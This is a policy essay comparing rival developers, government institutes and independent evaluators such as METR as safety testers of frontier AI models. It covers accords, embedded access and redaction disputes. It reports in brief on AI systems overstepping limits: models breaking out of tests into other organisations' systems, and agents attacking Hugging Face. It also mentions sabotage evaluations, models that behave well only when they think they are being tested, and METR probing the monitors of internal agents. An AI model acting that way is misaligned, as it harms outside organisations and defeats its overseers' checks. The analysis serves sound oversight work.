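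Once developers agree on a test, they can train for it. Someone therefore has to keep part of the test secret and replace that part regularly. A competitor can't do this, because it would know the questions its own models were going to be tested on. This is probably the best argument for combining a common standard with a neutral tester.

### Government institutes as testers

UK AISI already runs its own alignment evaluations. In the case study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, the institute tested whether models working as coding assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed instance. One of the models was a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, so the institute had earlier access than OpenAI or Anthropic gave each other in 2025. It built the test on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic that any other tester can download. That is some progress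 towards common scaffolding, though testers who use Petri can still choose different scenarios and graders. The choice of Petri also does not show that the institute was following the companies' example.

The American institute's independence is in doubt. According to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story that PBS News carried in November 2026, staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, were reporting informally to a White House office. The center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. A government tester doesn't sell models, but an administration that wants American companies to stay ahead may not welcome a finding that one of their models is unsafe.

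Secrecy is another problem. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right were urging the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework. Until the framework is published, outsiders can't check whether a company follows it.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would combine industry expertise with government oversight. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it, and a federal agency supervises it. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*, the new body would test models before deployment for cybersecurity and biological risks, deceptive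 behaviour and other dangerous capabilities, and would keep changing its benchmarks. The tests for deception would overlap most with the 2025 exercise, and changing the benchmarks would make them harder to train for.

The proposal quickly won support. Musk, whose own plan for peer review appeared later that month, called it "certainly a good starting point for discussions", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "an important piece". Neither man promised in these remarks to submit models. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA. Without a similar law, a standards body would have little power over a developer that disliked its findings.

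In mid-September, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relayed a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body and that Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the talks began before Amodei called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Since CNN attributed the talks to Hassabis's essay, there is little reason to treat them as a consequence of the 2025 exercise, even though two of the three companies had taken part in it.

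### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the signatories agreed companies should set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems
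- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them

Under this scheme, the external evaluator mainly checks the company's controls rather than testing its models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested how each other's models behaved and learned almost nothing about how the other company supervised them. The two kinds of work complement each other, because an auditor might find excellent monitoring around a model that often lies, or hardly any around one that behaves well. The accord provides much more clearly for auditing controls than for testing models.

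The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could eventually produce the shared methods that the 2025 exercise lacked. But the accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start".

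Mascellino and Basu both connect the accord to that year's security failures, in which several companies' models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems, but neither mentions the 2025 exercise. Musk's signature is perhaps the most interesting, since he had spent the summer arguing for tests by rivals and the accord relies on independent outsiders.

### Anthropic and METR

In September Amodei had already committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators, which means letting outsiders work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there were no standards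 for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic was paying its own evaluator while saying that pooled or government money would be better.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a six-person team from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators who publish reasoned conclusions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team has company laptops, office space and about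 the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. OpenAI's testers had no comparable access in 2025.

Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

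METR's recent publications show how much the terms of a review matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but they had seen only the company's internal risk report and called the review "relatively lightweight".

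Two weeks later METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could still give its highest-level conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, a much broader right than the narrow categories in the October announcement would allow. The parties may have agreed to those terms earlier, but the new protections may not apply to every METR report.

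Redaction hasn't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But METR doesn't treat every redaction as suspicious. It examined five in March and judged that disclosing the redacted material would have had some disadvantage for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk (METR, 2026).

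### The dispute over control of the reports

Two days before Anthropic's October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators published, citing two people familiar with the talks. Yet in September, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported that the companies sought this control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

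Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could disclose substantial cuts.

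Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes an earlier case that is consistent with OpenAI's reply. In August, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research reported on the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. The two groups had spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had access to more than a thousand logs. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the groups flagged what they had left out. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing the company's comments. These changes may well have been improvements, but they are harder to judge than the marked deletions because readers can't tell whether a sentence has been softened.

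Anthropic's reply is more troubling. The company reserves the right to approve reports from new firms, which have the least standing to resist pressure. If Accenture counts as new, Anthropic both pays it and approves what it publishes.

The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. Embedded staff could carry secrets to a rival, and METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. One remedy under discussion, according to Reuters, is to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make it harder to compare developers, and an evaluator who has seen two of them from the inside is unusually well placed to judge good practice. METR, for example, spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor internal AI agents at Anthropic,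 in a study it published in March, and later took part in a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring systems. It found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

### Independence and the state of the science

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't revoke. He quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building which also hosts some of them. He says a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold counts against the idea that it simply does what the company wants. The point about authority is harder to answer, because although Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators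 station inside large banks, a bank can't remove its examiners.

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that evaluators have also been attacked for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on AI risk. Others wanted the evaluators to have more power. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions that OpenAI and Anthropic should meet when they embed evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

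Independence would not solve every problem with safety testing, because a neutral tester faces the same difficulties as a rival when models recognise a test or a scenario doesn't resemble real use. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that there were many questions about the state of the science as well as the field's independence. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Embedded evaluation is weak on repeatability because outsiders cannot repeat a judgement that rests on confidential documents and conversations with staff, whereas anyone with API access can rerun a published test.

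### Could a rival qualify?

Each kind of tester has different strengths, and none is best on every count:

| | Rival developer | Government institute | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Builds comparable models and brings its own tests | UK AISI designs its own alignment tests | METR specialises in evaluating advanced models |
| Depth of access | In 2025, released models over an API, with some safeguards relaxed | UK AISI tested a pre-release Claude model | METR uses Anthropic's offices and internal tools |
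| Conflict of interest | Gains when the other company looks bad | Has no model to sell but may face political pressure | Relies on the company for access and sometimes for pay |
| Freedom to publish | Both companies published in 2025 | UK AISI has published findings on named models | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can redact them, and it approves those of new firms |

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence. It defines expertise to include knowing how evaluations go wrong, for example when a model behaves well only because it believes it is in training. A competitor such as OpenAI easily meets the expertise requirement.

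Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI might meet these criteria more easily than Accenture, which has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic. Google, an investor in Anthropic, would not meet them, and neither would Microsoft. But the criteria guard against evaluators that favor the company. A rival is usually biased against the company, and it could satisfy every rule about equity and payment while still profiting from a damaging report.

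Anthropic most wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, which a rival also can't do. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's staff could read that information without publishing it, whereas showing it to OpenAI would have caused the harm Anthropic feared. Even competitors on good terms are likely to keep their most sensitive work from each other.

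Rival developers are better suited to inventing tests because they know what goes wrong in models like their own and have a strong incentive to look hard for faults. If they gave their tests to a neutral body to run and grade, the public would benefit from their scrutiny without having to trust a competitor's score, and a developer could submit an unreleased model without showing it to competitors.
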